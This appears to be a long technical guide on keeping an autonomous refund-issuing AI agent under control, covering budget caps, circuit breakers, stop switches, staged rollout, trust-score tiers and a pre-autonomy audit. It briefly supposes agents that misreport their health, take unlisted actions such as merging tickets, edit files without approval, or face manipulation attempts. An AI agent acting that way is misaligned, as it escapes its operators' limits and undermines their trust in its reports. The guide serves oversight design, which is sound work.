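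| Cap | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 20 refunds a day | The size of each refund, unless the gate limits that too |
| Money | $1,000 in refunds a day | Many small errors, such as 1,000 wrong refunds of $1 |
| Share of targets | At most 5% of the shop's servers restarting at once | Repeated restarts of the same few servers |
| Computing cost | $10 for each run of the agent | Harmful actions that are cheap to compute |

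A cap set as a share of the system grows with it, but needs a rule for small numbers, since 5% of ten servers is half a server. Most agents need more than one kind of cap. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to set limits before they deploy a trading algorithm. These limits cover the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses.

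Agent products often cap computing cost, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate limits for each pass through the agent's loop, each task and each day. Code outside the agent checks these limits before each call. As spending nears the daily limit, AWS recommends slowing the agent down and cutting off only the sessions that are out of control.

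Such a cap does little to limit harm. GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026), a draft for its Agentic Workflows, prices a sample model call at about half a cent. If the billing agent needed ten such calls for each refund, each refund would cost about 5.5 cents to compute, and GitHub's default cap of 1,000 credits ($10) per run would allow about 180 refunds, worth up to $18,000. An agent that reads a very long complaint could also reach the cap without issuing a refund.

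### The largest possible loss

With a cap on the number of actions, the operator can calculate the most that a fault can cost:

largest loss = daily budget × largest loss per action × days to detection

If the retailer allows 20 autonomous refunds a day of up to $100 each and finds any fault within three days, it can lose at most 20 × $100 × 3 = $6,000. This assumes that every refund is wrong and as large as possible, so the retailer doesn't need to know the agent's error rate. The bound holds only if the gate enforces the $100 limit and the three days include the time it takes to stop the agent. Three days is realistic only if the accounts team reconciles payments more often than it does now. If detection takes 30 days, the bound is $60,000.

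About 50 refunds pass the gate each day, so a budget of 20 leaves 30 for clerks to handle at $1 each. The budget would also run out every day, and the operator would soon stop treating that as a warning. The retailer can avoid this by giving the agent a random quarter of the cases, or 12 to 13 a day, and keeping the cap at 20. If complaints arrive independently, the agent would then need more than 20 refunds on fewer than one day in 50.

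The same fault in all 400 organisations could cost 400 × $6,000 = $2.4 million, even if each organisation stayed within its own budget. The vendor therefore also needs a fleet-wide cap. If the organisations average 12.5 autonomous refunds a day each, or 5,000 in total, a daily cap of 5,500 would lower the bound to $1.65 million. The vendor can't set the cap much lower without blocking ordinary refunds. Faster detection helps more. If the vendor reviews 100 random refunds from the whole fleet each day, it will almost certainly find a fault that makes even 5% of them wrong. Detecting and stopping the fault within one day would lower the bound further, to $550,000.

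The EU's trading rules also separate the two levels of control. When an investment firm lets clients trade through its own access to a market, every client order must pass limits that only the firm can change, whatever limits the client sets for itself.

A fleet-wide cap can't replace per-organisation caps, because one organisation with faulty data could use up everyone's allowance. Shared computing credits have the same problem. GitHub's *Cost centers now support AI credit pools* (2026) explains that, without a control, one part of a company can spend credits that another part's licences paid for.

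### Keeping the count right

The gate reserves the money for a refund before paying it. If the payment service confirms the refund, the gate records the money as spent. If the service clearly rejects the refund, the gate returns the money to the budget. If the connection fails, the refund may still have gone out, so the gate should keep the money reserved until it has read the result from the payment service. Releasing the money after a fixed time would let the agent overspend just when the payment service is having problems. The EU's trading rules similarly require firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it.

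Parallel workers need an atomic counter, which checks and changes the balance in one indivisible step, like the version check on an order. Otherwise, two workers that each pay out $64 can both read a balance of $200 and both write $136, when the correct balance is $72. The gate has to reserve money from both the retailer's budget and the fleet's, and return the first reservation if the second fails. One fleet-wide counter can easily keep up, since 24,000 decisions a day is an average of one every 3.6 seconds.

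A run can push usage past GitHub's daily credit cap because the software doesn't reserve credits for it in advance. According to GitHub's *Cost Management*, the software adds up the past 24 hours of use before a run starts and skips the agent if the total has reached the cap. With the current default of 5,000 credits a day, a run that starts when the total is 4,999 could use another 1,000.

The budget also needs a definition of a day. If it resets at midnight, the agent can issue 20 refunds at 23:55 and 20 more at 00:05. Also, 72 hours can include parts of four calendar days, which raises the retailer's bound from $6,000 to $8,000. A rolling window counts the refunds issued in the 24 hours before each request, so the agent can't exceed 20 in any 24 hours. However, if it uses the whole budget between 9:00 and 9:30 on Monday, it can't issue another refund until 9:00 on Tuesday. An additional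 limit of five an hour would spread the refunds out and give people time to notice a fault.

### When the budget runs out

The simplest response is to hold further refunds for a clerk. The gate should also alert the operator, because customers will be left waiting if nobody knows their refunds are on hold. GitHub's software logs a warning and opens an issue in the project when it skips the agent. An agent that can't pay a refund may try to offer the customer something else, such as a voucher, so one budget should cover every way it can give away money.

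An outsider can use up a budget on purpose. The cooldown limits each customer to one refund in five days, but someone with 100 accounts could rotate through them and claim 20 $1 refunds every morning. The retailer would lose only $20 a day, but honest customers would have to wait for a clerk for the rest of the day. The same trick could do more damage if used against an agent that restarts servers, because it might leave no budget for repairs during a real outage.

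Setting the cap in money makes the attack more expensive. The gate shouldn't count refused proposals against the budget. GitHub can limit how often each user starts a workflow, for example to five runs an hour, but by default this exempts users with write access to the project. Per-user limits also fail against an attacker with enough accounts. The retailer could reserve part of the budget for customers whose accounts are at least a year old.

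Ordinary use can exhaust a budget too, and operators may respond by removing it. In June 2026, an agent that reviews code changes for the software project Java.Interop stopped working after it used 5,502 credits, exceeding GitHub's default cap of 5,000. jonathanpeppers (2026) explains in *Disable daily AIC guardrail for PR reviewer workflow* that the project had never chosen a cap. The developer wrote "I don't want either ceiling on this workflow" and set the daily and per-run caps to −1, which disables them.

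A colleague approved the change, and the developer copied it to other projects the same day. In one of them, the per-run setting of −1 interfered with the agent's access to its model, so jonathanpeppers (2026) replaced it with a cap of 100 million credits. At one cent per credit, the cap allows $1 million per run.

These caps only limited computing cost, so removing them didn't let the agent do anything new to the code. If the retailer removed its refund budget when it ran out, it would no longer have a limit on its losses. The settings page should therefore show how changing the budget affects the largest possible loss. For example, doubling the budget to 40 refunds a day raises that loss from $6,000 to $12,000. Temporary increases should expire automatically.

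The EU's trading rules are stricter. A firm may override a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it. For computing budgets, GitHub's *Managing AI credits* recommends weekly reviews during rollout and monthly ones once use is stable.

### GitHub's defaults and exceptions

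The Java.Interop developer could remove the cap because GitHub's credit limits are defaults that anyone closer to the workflow can change. GitHub's *Governance* describes how an enterprise's value passes to its organisations and then to their repositories. The most specific value applies, and a workflow's own setting overrides them all. An enterprise limit of 2,000 credits a day therefore doesn't prevent a repository from using 10,000. For a refund budget, the gate should apply the lowest value, as it does with autonomy tiers.

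The example file in *Governance* sets limits of 5 million credits ($50,000) per run and 15 million credits ($150,000) per day. An operator who copied the file would have almost no protection. *Cost Management*, which describes an older version of the software, gives the same numbers as limits on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so they may be left over from a change of unit.

According to the *AI Credits Specification*, the software skips the daily cap check when a person starts a workflow by hand or with a command, because blocking it would defeat the purpose of the request. It also skips the check when another workflow makes the call, and leaves the budget to that workflow. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) warns that a user's personal budget doesn't apply when the organisation pays for the computing. An operator therefore has to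 check that a budget still applies after any change to how the agent starts or who pays for it.

GitHub limits some actions as well as computing cost. By default, a run can assign work to only one other agent and start only one other workflow. If each agent could start three more, the third round would add 27 agents instead of one.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

A limit has to be able to block actions. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trading firm Knight Capital had a relevant limit in 2012, but the limit couldn't stop the firm's software. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

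On 1 August, one of Knight's eight order-routing servers still contained old code, and a reused flag activated it. The code split customers' orders into smaller ones, but it no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending them. In 45 minutes, it generated over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades. At their average rate, these trades would have passed the limit in about a second. But Knight hadn't linked the limit to any control that could block orders. Staff had to watch a monitoring program that didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

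Knight had checks for erroneous orders, but they ran before the orders reached the faulty software. The retailer's gate has a similar weakness. It reserves money in step 6 and sends the refund in step 7, so a fault in the sending code could pay many refunds for one reservation. An idempotency key prevents exact repeats. The vendor should also continuously compare the refunds the payment service reports with those the gate approved. Knight did not compare the orders entering its router with those leaving it.

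### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can stop the agent before it has used up its budget. The limits below are illustrative.

| Signal | Possible cause | Stop the agent at |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that fail verification | The payment code or the payment service is faulty | 3 of the last 20 |
| Refunds that the gate didn't approve | A fault after the gate, or a stolen key | The first one |
| Refunds that staff report as wrong | The agent or its data has changed | 2 in a day |
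| Proposals per hour | Wrong data, an attack or a real surge | 3 times the usual number |

The signal that trips a breaker has to arrive quickly. The EU's trading rules require alerts within five seconds of the event, while the accounts team's monthly check would come far too late. The signal also has to come from outside the agent, because a faulty agent may report that all is well.

The last signal is useful when the facts are wrong. Kubernetes faces this problem when it evicts programs from machines that have stopped responding. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, it normally waits five minutes, then clears at most one machine every ten seconds. It slows down when many machines in the same zone (a part of the data centre network that can fail separately) look unhealthy at once.

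| Machines that look unhealthy | What Kubernetes does by default |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 55% of a zone | Clears up to one machine every 10 seconds |
| 55% or more of a zone, in a cluster of more than 50 machines | Clears up to one every 100 seconds |
| 55% or more of a zone, in a smaller cluster | Stops |
| All of one zone, while others work | Clears up to one every 10 seconds |
| All machines in every zone | Stops |

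In the last case, Kubernetes treats the problem as a failure of its own connection to the machines. Moving every program would turn a monitoring fault into a real outage. If only one zone is completely unhealthy, Kubernetes keeps moving programs at the normal rate, because the purpose of having several zones is to move work to the healthy ones. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* gives the limit for a small cluster in Amazon's managed version as 100,000 machines, so in practice evictions stop where standard Kubernetes would only slow them.

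The retailer can adopt the same rule and treat a sudden rise in proposed actions as a sign that the evidence may be wrong. Suppose its payment service starts to list every charge twice. Every order then appears double-charged, and the preconditions pass because the gate reads the same faulty list. But if the agent normally proposes six refunds an hour and now proposes 60, the gate can hold them all until a person has checked some charges against the bank's records. If the retailer really has charged everyone twice, a person should still decide how to correct it.

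A breaker will sometimes stop an agent that is working correctly. If complaints arrive independently at an average of six an hour over a ten-hour day, the retailer will reach 18 in one hour by chance about once in five years. Across 400 such organisations, this would happen about every four days. Real complaints cluster, for example after a sale, so the vendor should expect more false alarms than this. At the retailer, a false alarm that lasts a day sends about 12 more refunds to clerks, which costs $12 and causes some delay. An agent that restarts failing servers may need a higher limit, because each false alarm could prolong an outage.

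### Stop switches

Knight's staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An operator should be able to stop the agent before looking for the cause.

Nobody with less authority than the person who set a stop should be able to override it. GitHub has an organisation-wide setting that prevents agents from opening pull requests, but a single repository can switch them back on. The setting also takes effect only if its value is exactly "false". If an administrator mistypes the word during an incident, agents can continue to open pull requests. A stop switch for refunds should instead allow them only when it is explicitly set to "on".

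The EU's trading rules require firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Firms must also know which algorithm or client each order came from, so that they can cancel only some of the orders. The retailer's gate can likewise drop any refunds it hasn't sent. If it has sent a refund but received no response, it should keep checking the result without sending anything new. Other actions can be dangerous when half finished. If the agent has taken a server out of service to restart it, the software should bring the server back before shutting the agent down. The EU rules similarly require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

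A person should deliberately decide when to restart. Under the EU rules, a trading system must switch itself off after repeating a strategy a set number of times and stay off until a designated staff member re-enables it. The retailer's operator can lift a stop that applies only to the retailer, but only the vendor should be able to lift a fleet-wide one. Refunds the gate held during the stop should go back to step 1, like those that waited for approval. The gate should release them gradually, because a sudden rise could trip the breaker again.

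The stop switch may not work if the gate's code is faulty. The retailer therefore needs a second way to stop the agent that works even when the agent's platform is failing, such as revoking the agent's key on the payment service's website, with a login that doesn't depend on the vendor.

Stock exchanges provide this kind of outside control in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second. The venue must also be able to suspend a member's access, according to Better Regulation's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, which reproduces the rule. A payment service could similarly enforce its own cap on the agent's daily refunds, which would hold even if the gate failed.

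Revoking a key may not stop the agent immediately. If the payment service gives the agent temporary passes that last 15 minutes, a pass issued just before the retailer revokes the key may keep working until it expires. The retailer should find out how long this delay is before it switches on refunds, and include it in the time to detection when calculating its largest loss.

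## Going live in stages, and stepping back

A budget and a working stop switch limit what the retailer can lose once the agent acts alone. The retailer can lower the risk further by going live in stages. Shadow mode tests the agent's decisions, but testing the payment code requires real payments, and seeing how customers react requires letting the agent handle a share of the live refunds.

### From shadow mode to full volume

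The table gives a sequence for refunds up to $100. The durations and limits are illustrative.

| Stage | Entry condition | Minimum duration | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The suppression tests succeed, and the operator has fixed the error limits and the number of cases | 4 weeks, including a month-end | Reviewers estimate that at most 1% of refunds are wrong, and find none to the wrong customer |
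| Approval of each refund | The live credential works on a test order, and clerks receive seeded cases | 2 weeks | Each approved refund appears exactly once in the payment records, and at most 1% of proposals are wrong after correcting for errors that clerks miss |
| Live share: a random tenth for one week, then a random quarter | The budget is 20 refunds a day, the stop switch works, and staff check payments at least every three days | 6 weeks | At most 1% are wrong, and customers don't write again noticeably more often than after a clerk's refund |
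| Full volume | The operator accepts a higher largest loss and resets the budget and circuit breakers | 4 weeks | No demotion in that time; the next action class may then go live |

The retailer's first shadow run, with an estimated 3.9% of refunds wrong, would fail the first exit condition. The vendor would have to fix the causes, such as phone agreements that nobody recorded, and start a new run.

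For ordinary wrong refunds, the limit applies to the estimated error rate. Requiring an error-free log would exclude good agents. An agent that is wrong once in 200 refunds is well below the break-even rate of 1.6%, but it would make about seven mistakes in the 1,400 refunds of a four-week shadow run. A limit of 1% leaves some room for sampling error, and the budget caps the loss if the estimate is still too low.

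The approval stage covers what shadow mode had to leave out, such as the permissions of the live credential. It handles about 700 payments in two weeks. If none fails or goes out twice, and payment faults are independent, the fault rate is probably below 3/700, or 0.43%.

In the live share, the agent handles a quarter of the volume, so over five weeks it issues about 440 refunds and clerks issue about 1,310. If one customer in ten normally writes again, a difference between the two groups of less than about three percentage points could be chance. The retailer would therefore notice only if the agent annoyed many customers.

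At full volume, a budget of 65 refunds a day would run out about as rarely as the budget of 20 did in the live share, but it would raise the largest possible loss over three days from $6,000 to $19,500.

The next class might be refunds from $100 to $200. It starts in shadow mode, because larger amounts may attract different claims. Its shadow run can overlap with the last stage of the previous class, but two classes shouldn't go live in the same week, because if complaints rose, the retailer couldn't tell which class had caused them.

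This sequence takes 12 weeks to reach full volume. If 1% of refunds are wrong, letting the agent act alone saves $1 − 0.01 × $64 = $0.36 per refund, or $18 a day. If 3.9% are wrong, it loses about $1.50 per refund, or $75 a day. Delaying an agent with a 1% error rate by a month therefore costs about as much as running one with a 3.9% error rate for a week.

### Which organisations go first

The vendor also has to choose the order in which its 400 organisations go live. If it has its own support desk, it can start there. The next candidates are organisations with live payment data, common returns terms, an operator who responds quickly, and enough refunds to reveal a fault within weeks.

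The table assumes that the vendor picks each wave at random and that every organisation runs the live share, with a largest loss of $6,000. The last column covers 20 organisations that share an unusual payment system.

| Wave | Organisations added | Total live | Largest loss from one shared fault | Chance that at least one of the 20 is live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | $30,000 | 23% |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | $150,000 | 73% |
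| 3 | 75 | 100 | $600,000 | Over 99% |
| 4 | 300 | 400 | $2.4 million | 100% |

A small wave limits the loss but probably misses faults that affect only a few organisations. The vendor can improve its chance of catching them by including one organisation with each payment system in the second wave.

How quickly the vendor can investigate faults also limits the size of a wave. If one organisation in ten has a local fault and engineers can resolve five faults a week, the third wave will take them a week and a half. The fourth will take six weeks, so the vendor should spread it over at least that long.

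Volunteers are convenient for the first wave but aren't representative. An operator who asks for autonomy early probably has cleaner records and pays more attention to the agent. Suppose 0.5% of refunds are wrong at the 60 organisations that volunteer, and 3% are wrong at the other 340. The vendor would measure 0.5%, although the average across all 400 is about 2.6%. Attentive operators also report faults sooner, so the vendor would underestimate how long other organisations take to detect them.

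Shadow runs can show how much the volunteers differ from other organisations. They don't move money, so many operators who aren't ready for autonomy may still agree to one. The vendor can then compare the two groups' error rates before it promotes anyone. For later waves, it can pick organisations at random and ask their operators to take part. Some will refuse, and the vendor should check whether they have something in common, such as an overnight data load.

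### Microsoft's phased rollout of sign-in rules

Microsoft has built stages like these into a product, although its stages apply to groups of people within one organisation. Microsoft Entra manages sign-ins to an organisation's systems, and its Conditional Access policies set requirements such as a second proof of identity. A badly designed policy can lock out the whole workforce. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes an AI agent that plans a five-phase rollout of a new policy.

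The policy has to start in report-only mode and apply to all users, and the organisation needs at least five groups of users. The agent looks at each group's size, how often earlier policies blocked its members, and how often its members sign in. A group whose members rarely sign in may provide too little evidence. The rollout starts with small, low-impact groups and ends with large, high-impact ones. Administrators can change the groups in any phase that hasn't started.

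The agent then creates a copy of the policy and enforces it only for the groups in the first phase. The original policy stays in report-only mode for all users, which gives people in later groups a dry run. Similarly, while its agent handles refunds for a quarter of customers, the retailer can keep logging the refunds the agent would issue to the other three quarters, whom clerks still handle.

The agent recommends when to advance or roll back, but an administrator has to press "Move to next phase". If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during a phase, the software immediately pauses the rollout, returns the enforced copy to report-only mode, and sends the administrator a report on the failed sign-ins. If someone edits the policy's grant controls (the requirements for access), the software cancels the rollout, which is sensible because the earlier phases tested a different rule.

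The 10% limit can miss a complete failure in a small group. Suppose a phase covers 1,080 people who all sign in equally often, and the policy locks out a branch office of 80. Only 7.4% of sign-ins fail, so the rollout continues. An administrator can press "Mark rollout as complete" at any time, which skips the remaining phases and applies the policy to all groups.

A 10% limit would be much too loose for refunds, since customers rarely report an extra payment.

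### A trust score out of 100

In its design for graduated autonomy, AWS bases promotion on a score from 0 to 100, calculated over an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read only |
| T2 | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
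| T3 | 71–90 | Act, while the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4 | 91–100 | Act with full access, with review only afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1. To enter a tier, it has to score 5 points above the bottom of that tier's range for the whole window. T4, for example, requires 96, and an agent drops out of T4 at 91. An agent whose safety score falls below a separate minimum loses a tier immediately, however good its other scores are.

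The window is too short for refunds. By the 3/n rule, 50 actions without an error still allow an error rate of about 6%, nearly four times the retailer's break-even rate. The retailer's agent would complete 50 refunds in one day. If the window rule means that 50 successive scores must all reach the threshold, the agent needs 99 actions, which takes two days and still allows an error rate of about 3%.

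The weights cause a larger problem. An agent with perfect scores on everything except accuracy reaches 96 with an accuracy of only 84%:

0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 100 = 96

It could therefore get 8 of its last 50 refunds wrong and still qualify for T4. Once there, it could get 17 of 50 wrong and stay, because its score would be 91.5. In practice, some of these mistakes would lower other scores too. AWS also caps the safety score when operators reject proposals, so if they reject 30%, safety can't exceed 70, but at T4 nobody reviews an action until after it has been taken.

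AWS offers the weights and tiers as a starting template but reports no results from agents that use them. The separate floor and the immediate demotion are worth copying. For refunds, the retailer should give accuracy a floor as well and replace the 50 actions with the numbers and durations in its stage table.

### Correction rates and a recorded decision

Weber and Taneja base promotion on how often people correct the agent, and calculate this separately for each skill. They divide the agent's outputs into successive windows of equal size. Promotion requires all of the following:

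- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- If a validated quality scorer exists, enough of the latest outputs pass it.
- A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

The system lowers the agent's tier automatically, without authorisation, if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the cases differ too much from those the agent has seen before. To regain the tier, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

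Because promotion requires the correction rate to fall, an agent that never needs a correction can't be promoted. With windows of 50 outputs, an agent that consistently needs correction in 1% of cases would meet this condition only about 27% of the time. An agent that used to need more corrections passes more easily. Requiring that the rate be no higher than before would remove most of this problem.

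The evidence for the design is thin. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison, all based on one collection of professional material, and a language model scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned the professional's methods. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals, and they didn't test the rules for promotion and demotion.

Still, a recorded authorisation suits the retailer because the operator is accountable for the refunds. The record should state who gave the authorisation, what evidence they saw and the largest loss they accepted.

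### When to step back

A demotion lowers the agent's tier until it qualifies again, whereas a circuit breaker only halts the agent until a person has checked. For most refund errors, demoting the agent one tier, to approval, is enough because customers still get their money and the log keeps growing. If the clerks' catch rate is poor, approval adds little protection and the class should return to shadow mode.

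The limit that triggers a demotion has to rise with volume. Suppose 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, the errors are independent and staff report each one the same day. During the live share, with 12 or 13 refunds a day, two wrong refunds in one day would happen by chance about once in 140 days. At full volume, this would happen about every 11 days, so the retailer would keep demoting an agent that had not changed. A limit of four a day would cause a false demotion about once in 570 days, though 400 such organisations would still have about five false demotions a week in total.

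A rise in corrections doesn't always mean that the agent has become worse. Weber and Taneja also consider that people's methods, or the criteria for judging the output, may have changed. If clerks start to reject refunds because the retailer has shortened its returns period, restoring last month's prompt won't help, because the agent needs the new terms. The retailer can demote the agent first and look for the cause afterwards.

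### Changes that cancel earned autonomy

The evidence for a tier applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools, data and rules. If any of them changes, some of that evidence no longer applies.

| Change | What the old evidence no longer shows | Fastest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | How the agent judges complaints | Replay past cases with the old and new versions |
| New or changed tool | Whether the agent calls it correctly | Test orders, then a shadow run |
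| New data source | Whether the facts are correct and recent | Compare both sources on the same orders, then a shadow run |
| New business rule | Which refunds are right | Have reviewers judge past cases under the new rule, then replay them |

In the AWS design, every change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers tests in a staging environment. The tests include attempts to manipulate the agent, and a single unauthorised tool call stops the release.

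These tests run when the vendor changes something, but the retailer can change its returns period or replace its payment system without telling the vendor. The gate should therefore store the versions of all five components with each promotion and compare them with the current ones before every refund. If any differ, the gate treats the tier as "act after approval". Microsoft similarly cancels a rollout after someone edits the grant controls.

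A model provider can also change a model without changing its name. To detect this, the vendor can regularly send the agent test complaints with known answers. AWS mixes such cases into a small share of live traffic, checks which tools the agent called and in what order, and keeps the results out of the production figures.

Requalification can be much faster than the original 12 weeks, because reviewers only need to judge the replayed cases where the old and new versions differ. Suppose the vendor replays last month's 1,500 refund cases and the versions disagree on 30. At two minutes each, reviewers need an hour. They find that the new version was wrong in 25 and the old version in 5, so the new prompt has added a net 20 errors in 1,500 cases, or 1.3 percentage points. An agent that was wrong in 1% of cases would now be wrong in 2.3%, above the break-even rate, so the vendor should withdraw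 the prompt. Two runs of the same version would also disagree on some cases, but each would be wrong about equally often.

If the replay goes well, the new version can run in shadow for a week while the old one continues to pay refunds. Both receive the same complaints, so reviewers again need to judge only the cases where they differ. The new version then handles a tenth of complaints live for another week, to test the payments. The whole process takes about two and a half weeks, and the retailer keeps the benefit of the old version throughout. If the vendor changes its prompt every week, no version will ever finish these tests, so the vendor should combine small changes into one release a month.

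The old version can't always continue. If new returns terms apply from Monday, an agent that still follows the old ones will be applying the wrong terms, so refunds have to go back to approval until the new version has qualified.

### When the rollout system fails

A staged release limits the damage from only those parts of a change that go through it. In each of four large outages, the company had released one part of a change gradually and another part to everyone at once.

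| Outage | What the company released gradually | What it sent everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The security software | A file of detection rules |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Code for new quota checks | Policy data with blank fields |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A change to database permissions | A file generated from that database |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A larger memory buffer | A command to switch off a test tool |

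CrowdStrike's security software, called a sensor, runs on its customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, new sensor versions went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. That choice didn't cover detection rules, which arrived separately. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of rule could use 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Tests and the first live rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so nothing went wrong for months. On 19 July, a new rule looked for a specific value there, the sensor read beyond the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

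CrowdStrike now sends new rules to successively larger rings of computers and waits after each one. Customers can also choose where and when to install the rules, and CrowdStrike's *Content update policy* shows how to set a ring and a delay in hours for each category of content. The document's sample policy for critical systems delays one category by 72 hours but sets no delay for rapid-response content, the category that caused the crash. Those systems would still get rapid-response content only at general availability, after the early-access ring.

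Google Cloud released the faulty code region by region from 29 May 2025, but the code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report, which states that no such policy existed during the rollout, so the staged release never tested the code. On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. The system copied it worldwide within seconds, and the software that checks requests crashed in every region. Engineers took about 40 minutes to switch the new checks off everywhere. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because all the restarting programs overloaded a shared database.

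Google promised to copy such data slowly enough to detect problems, and to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default. The report doesn't describe any way for customers to control the timing.

Cloudflare's network delivers and protects traffic for other companies' websites. In November 2025, the company was gradually changing permissions in a database (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a program generated a bot-detection file from this database and sent it to every machine in the network. Where the new permissions applied, the file was twice as long and exceeded a limit, which caused the software that routes traffic to fail. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

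Less than three weeks later, engineers were gradually enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal test tool couldn't handle the new size, so they turned the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), they used an established kill switch, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule before. Using it this way triggered an old bug, and part of the network returned errors for about 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare had begun work on safer configuration changes after the November outage but hadn't finished it.

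Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release configuration the same way as software, first to employees, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team has to define in advance what counts as success and how to roll back. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that by May 2026 most internal configuration changes went out gradually with automatic rollback. For at least one major service, the most critical groups of customers now receive updates more slowly than the rest, at a pace set by Cloudflare rather than by the customers.

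The vendor of the billing agent can make the same mistake with anything that all 400 organisations share, such as a prompt template, the code that reads payment records or the vendor ceiling. Shared gates carry this risk too. In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter behind all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). The vendor should therefore release changes to rules and data in the same waves as changes to the agent.

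A wave also counts only if the changed code has run. Suppose the vendor adds a check for orders paid partly by gift card, which account for one refund in 500. The first wave of five organisations handles about 250 refunds a day, so it would need six days to have a 95% chance of running the check at least once. Placing a test order with a gift card at each of the five is quicker.

Google and Cloudflare also decided that some of their checks should let traffic through when the checks themselves fail, since a website running without bot detection is better than one that is down. A refund gate that fails must instead refuse the refund. Cloudflare's other remedy, returning to the last working configuration, is also unsafe for autonomy tiers because it could undo a recent demotion.

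Raising a tier can wait for the next wave, but lowering one has to take effect everywhere at once, so a stop has to use the kind of instant, global route that failed at Cloudflare in December. The vendor can make this safer by testing the stop switch in each wave. It can stop refunds at one organisation for ten minutes during working hours and check that new proposals reach a clerk and that ticket tagging still works.

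## What to audit before enabling autonomy

The operator should check the retailer's own installation before the agent pays any refund alone. All the controls described so far depend on settings, credentials and people that differ between organisations, so a gate that works at the other 399 may still be misconfigured at this one. The vendor can test its stop switch in every wave, but the retailer's operator is responsible for the refunds there. The check takes two people about a day once the shadow run and the approval stage are complete.

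### Six steps and the proof for each

| Step | Proof to demand | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effective settings | An export from the live gate with the value in force for each action class and where it came from | A screenshot of the settings page |
| 2. Access rights | The payment service's own list of what the agent's credential can do, and a record of failed attempts to exceed it | The vendor's description of the integration |
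| 3. Action list | Every change the agent made in 30 days, matched to an action class | The vendor's list of tools |
| 4. Shadow report | A rate for each kind of error, with the sample, versions and dates | One overall accuracy figure |
| 5. Logs | A stranger's written account of one refund | A sample entry that the vendor picked |
| 6. People | A name, a deputy and a measured response time for alerts, restarts and appeals | An organisation chart |

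Auditing in this order saves work. If step 1 shows that the live agent runs a newer prompt than the one in the shadow report, the operator can stop there, because step 4 would fail anyway.

The export in step 1 has to include defaults that nobody at the retailer chose. Azure SRE Agent, for example, can display "Review" while its scheduled tasks act without approval. The operator can check the export by submitting a harmless test proposal in each class and seeing which tier the gate applies. A tier's name is weak evidence of what agents can do without approval. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service in which AI agents help scientists build and run large computing jobs. Its default level is "approve", yet the agents edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking.

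In step 2, the operator tries to exceed the listed permissions with a refund to a different card, a refund on another organisation's test account and a refund of $101. The gate should stop all three. The operator also needs to know which of them the payment service would refuse if the gate failed. In PegasusAI Studio, every agent runs under the user's own identity, so it can't do anything the user can't. This would protect the retailer less, because a clerk's login may allow refunds of any size. The retailer's agent therefore needs its own, narrower credential. PegasusAI Studio also prompts the user before an agent writes anywhere else in the user's home folder, since such a write could change the agent's own permissions. The retailer should check that its agent can't edit the gate's settings or the help desk's automation rules.

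Step 3 starts from what the agent has done. Suppose the help desk's records show that the agent merged duplicate tickets, an action that isn't on any list. The gate should only observe unlisted actions, so either the merges bypassed the gate or the export in step 1 missed a default.

Cuneo and colleagues recommend that the shadow report state the claim, test method, pass mark, population, workload, version and how uncertainty was handled. The operator should also check that someone fixed the number of cases in advance and that reviewers caught the errors planted to test them. To find gaps in the log, the operator can pick 60 refund complaints at random from the help desk and look for each one in the log. If all 60 are there, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of missing cases.

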